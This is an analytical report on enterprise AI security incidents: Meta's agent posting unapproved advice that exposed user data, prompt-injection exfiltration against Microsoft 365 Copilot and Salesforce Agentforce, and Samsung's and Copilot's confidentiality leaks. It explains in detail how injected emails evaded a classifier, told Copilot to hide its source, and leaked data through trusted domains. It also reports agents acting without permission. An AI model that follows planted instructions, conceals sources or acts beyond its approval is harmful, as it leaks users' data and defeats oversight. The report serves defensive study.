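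This is a gap in how companies usually apply least privilege to agents. A security team can list all of an agent's permissions and still underestimate the harm it could do, because the people who read its output have permissions too. An agent that can only write text on a forum can affect any system its readers control, if one of them believes what it writes. An attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions in a document that lead the agent to give bad advice to an employee with far more access than the agent has. There is no sign that an attacker did this at Meta.

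Controls on the change itself would have helped. Meta could have required a second person to approve any change that opens user data to more staff. Software could also compare who can read a dataset before and after a change, and block the change or raise an alarm if the list grows unexpectedly. An alarm might at least have shortened the two-hour exposure. No published account mentions a second approver, and the exposure suggests that any automatic check was missing or too slow.

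Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal report referred to additional, unspecified issues behind the breach. Privacy Guides attributes a similar statement to an employee who spoke to The Information. That is plausible, since one person following bad instructions should not be enough to open sensitive systems to colleagues without clearance. But without knowing what those issues were, it is impossible to tell how much of the exposure was due to the advice and how much to a system that was already badly protected.

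### Meta's reply

Meta told The Information that "no user data was mishandled". According to Engadget, a source also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made data public. The Decoder attributes the second statement to Meta's spokesperson, so it is unclear whether Meta has said this officially.

The statement may well be true. The exposure was short, the people who gained access were employees, and most of them may never have known about it. Engadget suggests that Meta was simply lucky. But Meta has not explained how it checked, and a lack of evidence is reassuring only if the company logged every attempt to open the data. Even if the statement is true, people without authorisation could open user data, and Meta considered that serious enough for its second-highest rating.

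Meta also argued that a human could have given the same advice. It said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer… known better, or did other checks", as Braue quotes it. This resembles Amazon's "user error" defence, but Knowles reports that Meta confirmed the agent's faulty guidance had led to the exposure, whereas Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence.

An employee who followed a colleague's wrong answer on a forum could have exposed the same data. This is a good reason to blame the control on access changes rather than the employee. The control should have prevented the exposure no matter who wrote the advice, and someone who asks for help on a forum does so because they don't know the answer. If avoiding the exposure depended on "other checks", Meta could have made those checks compulsory.

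The comparison also leaves out that the engineer at Meta, the only person involved in answering, had not agreed to post the agent's answer. A human could have written the same words, but a colleague who answers a question has chosen to do so, usually has some idea of how sure they are, and will be around if things go wrong.

### What emerged later

Meta doesn't appear to have published a technical explanation or a list of fixes. ITPro reports that the incident prompted a security review, but the review's findings are not public. It is unknown whether the agent can still post without approval or whether a single employee can still make the same change.

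In August 2026, Reuters published an investigation into Meta's wider use of AI, and The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports some of its findings. In April, a few weeks after the exposure, an internal post warned that unchecked agents were carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Infrastructure teams had noticed warning signs about reliability as early as March. Major technical and security incidents, including possible data leaks, rose 40% from the previous year, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%.

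The April warning is in some tension with the argument that a human could have done the same, but it concerns actions that agents took themselves, and the agent in March only gave advice. The published findings don't mention the forum incident.

The 40% increase in incidents is also hard to interpret. Over a year, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220%, according to a June post by its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Changes that reached users rose only 36%. If these figures cover comparable periods and systems, which is uncertain, incidents per code change fell by more than half, while incidents per change that reached users stayed about the same. On that reading, incidents rose because Meta was making far more changes, with little extra benefit to users, and not because its agents made each change more dangerous.

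The investigation also describes a plan to restructure around an "AI-native" model, in which smaller groups of employees would rely more on agents (TechSpot). Meta later called off another round of major layoffs amid an increase in software bugs linked to reliance on AI (WIRED, citing Reuters).

### The "AI-driven impact" criterion

Meta's formal AI adoption mandate had been fully in force for more than a month when the exposure happened. Janelle Gale, its head of people, told employees in a 2025 memo that "AI-driven impact" would become central to performance from 2026, according to People Matters. Employees began documenting that impact in 2025. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that by 4 February 2026 the policy was fully active and affected promotions and bonuses.

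WIRED reports that in practice the criterion meant evaluating how much employees used chatbots and agents in their daily work. That is different from measuring their impact, since an engineer could in principle have a large impact with very little AI.

Some teams also had numerical targets. According to People Matters, central product teams had a goal for late 2025 of having agents support 55% of code changes. The division that builds AI infrastructure set targets of 50% to 80% for AI-assisted coding. Meta expected about 80% of mid-level and senior engineers to use its AI tools. It was unclear whether these targets counted in formal reviews, and none of them obviously covers answering a question on a forum.

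In January 2026 Meta announced Checkpoint, a review system that sorts employees into four groups, ties their bonuses to the result and increases the rewards for a good review. Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company was placing more emphasis on "rewarding outstanding performance". According to Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026), the new ratings and bonus multipliers were due to begin in the middle of the year. Employees could not have earned a bonus under them for using an agent in March, although they already knew the changes were coming.

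Meta and some former employees disagree about how strictly managers applied the AI criterion. About two dozen employees laid off in May sued Meta in July, alleging that usage correlated with labels such as "AI Native" and "AI First", and that people on health or family leave lost out because they could not build up usage. Meta denies the allegations, and its spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company never used the labels to evaluate performance. But in early September, WIRED reported that new review guidance replaced references to "usage of AI" and to employees' "AI Native" designation. The change suggests that both had mattered in earlier reviews.

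Under the new guidance, good results "can be supported by AI or other means". Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or adoption dashboards to evaluate their impact. Cost may have been one motive for the reversal. Gizmodo's *Meta is reportedly sending mixed messages to employees on tokenmaxxing* cites a June report that Google was limiting Meta's supply of AI tokens. Meta had begun rationing staff use over the summer. Neither WIRED nor Gizmodo links the reversal to the March exposure.

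No source connects the mandate to the exposure by saying, for example, that the engineer used the agent to improve a performance review, or that the other employee trusted its answer because management was promoting AI. The mandate could plausibly have contributed. Some employees told WIRED that they had felt pressure to use AI where it made no sense. Others described colleagues prompting tools frivolously to raise their usage numbers, a habit that an internal leaderboard encouraged until its creator took it down in April. Under that kind of pressure, an engineer might give an agent a colleague's question that they would otherwise have skipped or answered themselves, but an engineer who simply found the agent convenient would have done the same.

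Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about the software industry, has criticised Meta's incentives. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* summarises his argument that an engineer at Meta might keep their job after causing an outage with sloppy AI-generated code but could lose it for writing code by hand. Orosz was discussing the company's culture and a later failure, a wave of Instagram account takeovers on 30 May, not the forum incident.

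The link to the mandate is therefore weak. Meta's mandate was more formal than Amazon's, but no Meta executive is on record acknowledging, as Treadwell did, that safeguards were incomplete. The first failure was a missing or ineffective approval step for the agent's post. The more serious one was that a single employee could then open restricted data to other engineers by following advice that nobody had checked.

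## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce: instructions hidden in emails and web forms

Nobody was trying to cause harm in the failures at Amazon and Meta, but in 2025 and 2026 security researchers showed that an outsider could steal a company's data through its AI tools by sending an email, a link or a sales enquiry. Two flaws, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. A third, ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The researchers reported all three flaws privately, and the vendors fixed them before the details became public. Nobody has reported a theft through any of them.

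### How EchoLeak got an email into Copilot's input

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Itay Ravia's report for Aim Labs describes the attack in detail, and the Willison post quoted earlier is a commentary on that report. The later academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), from George Washington University, uses only public information and does not reproduce the attack, so the technical evidence comes from Aim Labs.

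Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can ask it questions, but outsiders can add text to the mailbox it searches by sending an email. The email in this attack needed no attachment or malware. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something about work. Copilot then retrieved part of the email and added it to the model's input, along with private files and the earlier conversation.

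The attacker therefore has to make the search pick the email. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, but systems of this kind usually turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and choose the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

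which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. An email about one topic has one vector, so only questions close to that topic will retrieve it.

Aim Labs considered repeating the same text with small random changes. A language model would still understand each copy, but the search might place the copies far apart, where they would match different questions. In a test on one of OpenAI's tools that turn text into vectors, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But Aim Labs did not know which tool Copilot used, so it used the simpler method described earlier, a long email divided under headings that match common staff questions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Aim Labs gives no success rate.

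Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent. The attack still works only if the victim asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email.

### The injection classifier

Microsoft had several defences to stop such an email from exposing the company's data. One was a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. It would probably have caught an email that addressed Copilot by name and told it to ignore its instructions. Aim Labs instead worded the email as a request to its recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.

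A classifier is unlikely to stop this reliably. People at work constantly email each other asking for information, and a request to find some figures and put them somewhere is dangerous only if a machine with access to the figures acts on it. A classifier strict enough to block every such request would also block many legitimate emails. Aim Labs partly blames training data, because good collections of real injections are scarce and attackers can vary the topic, tone and language. More data would help, but the attacker's email would still look much like an ordinary one.

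Once the email was in its input, the model followed the instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that input and attach it to a web address. The email also instructed its "recipient" not to refer to it, so Copilot did not mention the email as a source, and the employee had no obvious reason to suspect that an outsider had influenced the answer.

Aim Labs named this step an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company directs the model to data inside it without the user's consent. Willison doubts that ordinary prompt injection needs another name, but Aim Labs argues that precise names lead to precise defences. Its example is the "stack overflow", a kind of memory error. Programmers developed a specific way to detect it once they had distinguished it from related errors.

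The comparison is imperfect. Software can detect when a program has overwritten a particular piece of memory, but an employee who asks whether a client's email agrees with the contract wants the model to combine outside text with private data. Willison is probably right that the mechanism is not new, but the term does at least point to something designers can control, which is whether a stranger's email and a confidential file end up in the same input.

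### Link redaction

The attacker still had to get the data out. Copilot cannot send emails on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral, so Aim Labs had it put the stolen text in the address of a link in its answer. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and pictures.

Microsoft had anticipated this and built a filter to remove links to outside sites before the employee could see them. But the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, with the address directly after the words that the reader clicks. It missed links that put a short label there and gave the address elsewhere in the text, and the chat window still turned these into working links.

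The filter failed because it looked for a particular way of writing links instead of checking the addresses they pointed to. It would be safer to build the formatted answer first and then check every address in it, because the check would then not depend on how the model wrote the link.

This gap alone would still have required an employee to click a link. Aim Labs removed that step by having Copilot include a picture instead, which the browser loads automatically. The filter had the same gap for pictures.

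### The content security policy

The remaining barrier was the page's content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load material for a page. Copilot's list for images did not include the attacker's server, so the browser blocked the request that would have sent the stolen text there.

The list had about 30 entries, most of them Microsoft services. Some entries covered every address under a domain, including all of SharePoint, Teams and Bing. Aim Labs searched the list for a service that would fetch something from another address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites, which worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found one in Teams that needed no invitation.

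The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. The request included the attacker's address with the stolen text attached, and a Teams server contacted that address to fetch the supposed image. The browser had enforced the policy correctly, but a content security policy covers only the browser's own requests, not those a trusted server makes afterwards. If a service on the allowed list will contact any address it receives, an attacker can use it to send data to any address on the internet.

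An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input, such as the chat history, the files Copilot had just retrieved, or the names of the user and the company. This would usually be a small part of what the employee could open, and would tend to be material that someone was working on at the time.

### The fix, and how serious EchoLeak was

Microsoft started repairs by April 2025 and completed them in May, about four months after the report. It made the repairs on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack before the repairs. Aim Labs and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June.

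According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. CISA's assessment in the public record for CVE-2025-32711 also lists exploitation as "none" (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft runs the servers and could look for traces that nobody else can see, but Aim Labs does not explain how Microsoft checked.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, the figure most often quoted, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both considered the attack easy, requiring no account and no action by the victim, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted harm beyond the faulty component and a slight risk that an attacker could alter data.

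Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a live AI system. A research team carried out the theft as a demonstration. The claim to be first also depends on the attack needing no click from the user, since Willison sees EchoLeak as an extended version of the earlier exploits on his list.

The case study is more useful on defences, with a grid that rates eight of them against the steps of the attack. Reddy and Gujral call the grid theoretical in its caption and refer to "our tests" in the text, but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are informed opinion.

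Their best suggestion is to sort material by where it came from. Copilot would answer questions about internal matters from internal sources and would read outside emails only when the user asked for them. This would have stopped EchoLeak at the start, even with gaps in the later filters. The drawback is that an employee who asks where a deal stands might get an answer that ignores what the client wrote that morning. Microsoft's patches reportedly included an option to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, so customers may now be able to choose this protection despite that drawback.

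Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging outside text as untrusted. Tagging alone looks like a weak defense, because in a test by Ye and colleagues, the style of a text influenced the model more than its tags did.

### SearchLeak: an attack that needed one click

A year later, on 15 June, the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes another way to steal data through Copilot. The attack involves Copilot's Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. Some accounts confuse the attack with EchoLeak, but it has its own record, CVE-2026-42824, and works only if the victim clicks a link.

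A link to a search page can contain the search terms, so that clicking it shows the results immediately. Copilot's search page accepted such links, but Copilot followed the terms as instructions. An attacker could therefore write a link that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it.

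EchoLeak depended on the model treating an email as an instruction. In SearchLeak, the software put the attacker's words where the employee's own question belongs, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have followed them. That makes this part of the flaw easier to repair, for example by having the page fill in the search box and wait for the employee to press Enter.

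Microsoft again had a filter for the answer. When Copilot finished writing, the software wrapped the text so that the browser would display any web code in it as plain characters instead of running it. But Copilot shows its answer while it is still writing, so the browser requested the image before the filter acted.

Copilot's content security policy still blocked the attacker's server, so Varonis also needed a trusted service that would pass the request on. It used Bing, which can search for pictures similar to one at a given address. Bing's servers fetch that picture to analyse it, and this request delivered the stolen text to the attacker.

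In the demonstration, Varonis extracted an email's subject line, which contained a security code. The same method could reach anything the person who clicked had permission to search, including salary files or acquisition plans if the company had indexed them. A later case covers a separate problem, Copilot's handling of documents labelled confidential.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, rates SearchLeak as critical. It lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no action required from customers. Microsoft's numerical score was only 6.5, largely because the victim has to click. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

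Varonis advises staff to inspect links before clicking, especially links to Microsoft 365 with long, encoded search terms. Few employees could apply that advice, because legitimate links to online documents are often long and unreadable too. Varonis gives security teams better advice, which is to treat an answer as untrusted while it is still appearing on the screen and to check every trusted domain for services that fetch user-supplied addresses.

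### What became of the repairs after EchoLeak

Bing was on the list of image addresses that Aim Labs published in June 2025, and it was still there a year later. Anyone who had read about the Teams route could have asked whether other services on the list would also fetch an address on request. Either Microsoft didn't check Bing for this, or it did and missed the feature or accepted the risk.

Varonis had already used the search-link technique against the personal version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt. It was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise version, which is supposed to have stronger protections. Microsoft had evidently blocked particular attack routes without removing the same weaknesses elsewhere in its products.

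On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It came from Aim Labs, which by then had become Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. As in EchoLeak, an email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it in response to a legitimate request. The three attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed.

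*ReLeak* (Nexo Causal, 2026) describes the image route as going through Bing again. Microsoft patched the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, all after it patched SearchLeak. Cato knows of no real-world use of them. A headline in Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "campaign", but the hackers were Cato's researchers.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks and benefits from that conclusion. More researchers are also studying Copilot than in 2024, so a growing list of flaws doesn't prove that the product has become less safe. But Microsoft knew from early 2025 that an email could make Copilot leak data through an image and a trusted Microsoft service, and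 it was still closing a route of this kind in the second half of 2026.

A more thorough repair would stop the browser from loading any address that the model wrote. One defence in Reddy and Gujral's grid does roughly this by sending all images through a single server that accepts only addresses with a valid, expiring digital signature. Copilot's ordinary software could sign legitimate images, while an address the model wrote on an attacker's instructions would have no signature. This would have blocked the image route in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, but not ReLeak's file link or its use of code.

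### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry that reads customer records

Noma Security found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce in July 2025. Salesforce's main product is a database of a company's customers and potential customers (called leads). Its Web-to-Lead feature lets visitors to the company's website fill in a form, and their answers go straight into that database. Companies also use the feature to collect contacts at trade shows.

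Noma's researchers looked for a form field long enough to hold instructions. The name, company and email fields allow 40 to 80 characters each, but the description field allows 42,000, according to Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted in full in *ForcedLeak*. An attacker could write instructions in the description field. When an employee later asked the agent to look at the new enquiry and answer the person's questions, a task companies buy such agents to do, the agent would read the description and follow the instructions.

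Before building the attack, Noma asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", and Noma took this as a sign that the agent's limits were too loose. The test shows only that the agent would answer a question unrelated to sales. It doesn't show whether the agent had access to records it didn't need.

In Noma's demonstration, instructions in one enquiry made the Agentforce agent look up other leads' email addresses and add them to an image URL. Noma says sales plans, internal communications and years of customer history were also at risk, but demonstrated only the theft of email addresses.

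Least privilege would have helped more with Agentforce than with EchoLeak. Copilot leaked what was already in the model's input, and an assistant that answers questions about a company's files needs some of those files in its input. The Agentforce task concerned one enquiry from one person. If the agent had been able to open only that person's record while answering, an attacker could have stolen almost nothing. If agents also need other records to spot duplicates or look up earlier sales, they could read them in a separate step, without a stranger's text in the input.

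Salesforce also had a content security policy that limited where images could come from. One of the domains it trusted had expired, so Noma was able to buy it for $5. The browser then sent the data straight to Noma, without the trusted service that EchoLeak had needed to pass data on.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak* (2025), Salesforce corrected its list of trusted domains and then introduced a rule that stops agents from producing links to addresses the customer has not approved. The rule took effect on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Noma later raised its severity score from 9.1 to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

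In an alert to customers quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the rule as a defence for use "after a successful prompt injection". So Salesforce expects some injections to work, and is trying to stop data from leaving when they do. This is realistic, but it depends on which domains customers approve. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used, or risk disrupting the service. An administrator in a hurry may approve too many, and a customer that approves its own domain and later lets it expire would recreate the original flaw on a smaller scale.

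In August, between Noma's report and the new rule, Salesforce also began requiring a person to confirm certain actions because of the risk of prompt injection. The actions listed in its *Security Advisories* include changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce does not connect this change with Noma's report. The requirement would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent only read records and wrote an answer containing an image, and neither action was on the list.

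No account of ForcedLeak describes an actual theft. In its public statement, Salesforce described the patches but did not say whether it had looked for earlier attacks. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text. Hostile text could have stayed in the database for months before an employee asked Agentforce about it, so customers would have had to check old leads as well as recent ones.

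Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that such flaws were "endemic" to agents that use retrieval. He was selling a remedy for them, but the two attacks do share most of their steps.

| | EchoLeak (2025) | ForcedLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the outsider's text gets in | Email to an employee | Description field of a public enquiry form | Search terms inside a link |
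| What the employee does | Asks Copilot a question about work | Asks the agent to handle the enquiry | Clicks the link |
| Data within reach | Whatever is in the model's input | Customer records the agent can look up | Anything the employee can search |
| Check on the answer | Missed one way of writing links and images | None reported | Acted after the image request had gone |
| Trusted address that let the data out | Teams | An expired domain | Bing |

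In all three attacks, the data left through an image from an address on the vendor's trusted list. A vendor can make such a list quickly, but must then keep track of what every service on it can do and who owns every domain. Microsoft and Salesforce did not do this well enough.

### The mandate link

The mandate link is absent, since no source ties EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ForcedLeak to an adoption mandate. Aim Labs, Varonis and Noma attribute the flaws entirely to the design of the products, and neither Microsoft's advisory nor Salesforce's statement mentions pressure on staff to use AI or to release the products quickly. Whether a mandate was in force has no single answer because the flaws affected many companies. Some of Microsoft's and Salesforce's customers probably had one, but this can't be checked because nobody has published a list of exposed companies.

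An adoption mandate at a customer could not have created these flaws, but it could have increased the company's exposure to them. More than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their work by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and each of them decided how many employees would have it. EchoLeak worked only on people who used Copilot. Suppose an attacker emails $n$ employees who use it, and each has a probability $p$ of asking a question that retrieves the email and leaks something. If the employees behave independently, the chance of at least one leak is

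$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, the attacker has about an 18% chance of success in a trial with 20 users and more than a 99% chance in a rollout to 500. Aim Labs published no such rate, so the 1% is only an illustration, but the chance rises steeply with the number of users for any small $p$.

A usage target could also raise $p$, because each additional question about work is another chance for Copilot to retrieve the email. Repeatedly asking for an inbox summary just to meet the target would add to the risk, but asking for a joke probably would not.

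The risk would be the same at a company whose staff all took up Copilot because they liked it, since it depends on how many people use the assistant and what it can open on their behalf. A company that gives the assistant to everyone at once, before checking who can read which files, exposes more data to the next flaw of this kind.

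## Leaks without an attacker: Samsung in 2023 and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026

Like Meta's exposure, the failures at Samsung and in Microsoft 365 Copilot involved no attacker. In March 2023, staff in Samsung's semiconductor division pasted source code and the text of a meeting into ChatGPT, less than three weeks after the company had allowed them to use it. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential and set it to ignore. Unlike Samsung's employees, who gave confidential material to a public tool, the Copilot users were using an approved tool as intended.

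### What Samsung's staff pasted into ChatGPT

Samsung originally barred ChatGPT to avoid leaks, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*. It began allowing it on 11 March 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 768*. On 30 March, the Economist Korea published *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), which described three leaks from the semiconductor division.

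CIO Dive summarises the three Samsung leaks. One employee pasted faulty source code from a program that downloads factory measurements from a database into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to improve it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text and asked ChatGPT for minutes. ChatGPT needed the confidential material for each of these jobs, so employees would have found it hard to follow a general warning to be careful and still get much use out of the tool.

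OpenAI stored prompts to improve its models unless users opted out, and had warned that it was "not able to delete specific prompts", as Rappler reported. Samsung therefore had no reliable way to get the material back. A machine translation of Jeong's article in *Concerns turned into reality… As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Dissent, 2023) says the material was entered as "learning data for American companies". That goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI may never have trained a model on those prompts, and a model trained on them would not necessarily be able to repeat them. None of these accounts reports that a competitor obtained the code.

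The details rest mostly on Jeong's report, and Samsung did not respond to CIO Dive. But the company's later restrictions make the report credible, and the behaviour was probably common. According to figures from the security company Cyberhaven, cited by Rappler, 8.2% of employees had used ChatGPT at work by 21 March and 6.5% had pasted company data into it. If both figures cover the same workforce, about four in five of those who used it had pasted in company data. Some of that data may have been harmless, and Cyberhaven sells tools for detecting such leaks.

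### From a ban to a company-wide rollout

Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, which is about 1,000 characters of English or 340 of Korean in the usual encoding. The limit would stop someone from pasting in a whole meeting transcript at once, but they could still paste it in pieces, and even a short prompt can hold a password or a production figure. Jeong reported that Samsung was also considering an in-house AI service and that employees could face discipline.

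By early May Samsung had banned generative AI tools and warned in an internal memo that misuse could lead to "termination" (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). A ban prevents such leaks only if people obey it, and it takes away a tool that the three employees evidently found useful.

Samsung has since changed its policy, and in June 2026 it began letting staff across its affiliates use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It said it would strengthen its security framework as it did so (The Investor). The consumer-device division ran a trial with 2,500 employees in April and May (Digital Today), then opened the three services on 12 June (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). The semiconductor division was already using Claude and added ChatGPT the same day, with Gemini due later in the year (TechBriefly,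 2026).

OpenAI also agreed to supply Samsung with ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding agent, Codex (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*). AI News reports that the enterprise version includes data protection and lets a company control who has access. By August, Samsung's System LSI chip business was using Claude Code for semiconductor work, according to Shaik (2026, *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development*).

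An enterprise contract can limit what the supplier does with a prompt, but the prompt may still go to the supplier's servers. Samsung has now accepted, on better terms, some of the risk it refused in 2023. Its competitor SK Hynix reportedly still restricts general outside AI agents, and a semiconductor industry official told Edaily that the industry is highly sensitive to sending any information to external servers.

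The 2023 leaks at Samsung were not linked to a mandate. The company had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT, but no account mentions a target, a reward or a requirement. Lifting the ban probably made the leaks more likely.

The 2026 policy comes much closer to an adoption mandate. *이재용 "조직 송두리째 바꿔라"… 삼성 AI 전면 도입* (조, 2026), published in the Korean daily Financial News, reported that all 67 of Samsung's domestic affiliates would bring AI into all their work from 9 June, following an instruction from the chairman, Lee Jae-yong. Chief executives will directly oversee its use in eight business functions, and Samsung plans to train every employee by the end of the year. These reports don't mention individual usage targets or penalties. The policy came three years after the leaks, so it could not have contributed to them.

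### How labels and data-loss rules work

Many companies try to avoid leaks like Samsung's by giving staff an approved assistant and marking the material it should not use. In Microsoft 365, the mark is a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", which a person or a program attaches to a file or email. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, the label is readable text in the item's metadata and stays with the item when someone moves it.

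A label can also encrypt the item and restrict who may open it. Without encryption, the label is only information that other software has to read and act on.

An administrator can set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop Copilot from processing anything that carries one or more chosen labels. When an employee asks a question, Copilot may still list a labelled email among its sources, but it should not read the email's contents or use them in the answer (Microsoft).

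Tony Redmond tested this by sending a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Redmond described the test in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), on his site, Office 365 for IT Pros.

These rules leave gaps even when they work. According to Microsoft's documentation, they don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. They originally covered files only in Microsoft's online storage, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announces an extension to other locations, including an employee's own computer. A separate kind of rule checks what employees type into a prompt for sensitive data such as card numbers, but it cannot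 scan files uploaded with the prompt, so it would not stop an employee from uploading a meeting transcript, much as one did at Samsung.

### The Copilot fault

The rule for labelled emails was fairly new when it failed. Microsoft had scheduled its general release for late August to late September 2025. On 3 February 2026, the company reported in service notice CW1226324 that a "code issue" was letting Copilot pick up labelled items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Redmond reports that other folders did not appear to be affected.

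Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Redmond. The Stack saw a log showing that Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of recording the fault on 3 February. But on 19 February Microsoft was still deploying the patch to some customers, and it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. It later said it had deployed the fix worldwide. The fault therefore lasted at least 13 days, and about four weeks or more for some customers.

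The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was when an update broke the rule or only when customers first complained. If it was only when they first complained, the rule might have been failing since its release. Redmond asked Microsoft to publish a report that would settle the question.

Few people noticed Microsoft's first alert until BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later, perhaps partly because of its wording. The alert described Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which an administrator could easily take to mean that the summaries were poor.

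Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". This is plausible, because Copilot answers with the permissions of the person asking, and the emails were the user's own drafts and sent mail, stored in Outlook's desktop version. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably included other people's earlier emails in the same thread, but the user would normally have had access to those too.

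The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that the contents of any processed emails would stay with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed (TahawulTech).

So there is no evidence that the wrong person read an email, but the fault could still matter to a customer. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI system would process its correspondence, and the firm would have broken that promise even if only the lawyer saw the summary. The lawyer might also paste the summary into another document without realising that it came from a labelled email. The rule also helped defend against prompt injection, since an attack like EchoLeak can steal only what enters the model's input.

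Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact". That is true only in the sense that customers' settings had not changed, since Copilot included emails that the rule was meant to exclude. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations. It also did not say how many customers were affected, though it classed the fault as an "advisory", which usually means a limited problem (Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*).

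Redmond's criticism of Microsoft's testing seems fair. Sent Items normally keeps a copy of every confidential email a user sends, so it was an obvious place to check the rule.

Encryption probably would not have helped much. Copilot can summarise an encrypted file only if the user has permission to view it and to extract its contents (Microsoft), but the affected emails were the users' own, and the author of an encrypted email normally keeps full rights over it.

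### Old permissions and a better search

Copilot can also reveal confidential material to the wrong employee even when the software works correctly. Suppose that in 2019 a manager shared a spreadsheet of salaries through a link that anyone in the company could use, because two colleagues needed it quickly. The manager has since left, but the permission remains. Nobody else has opened the file because nobody else knows it exists.

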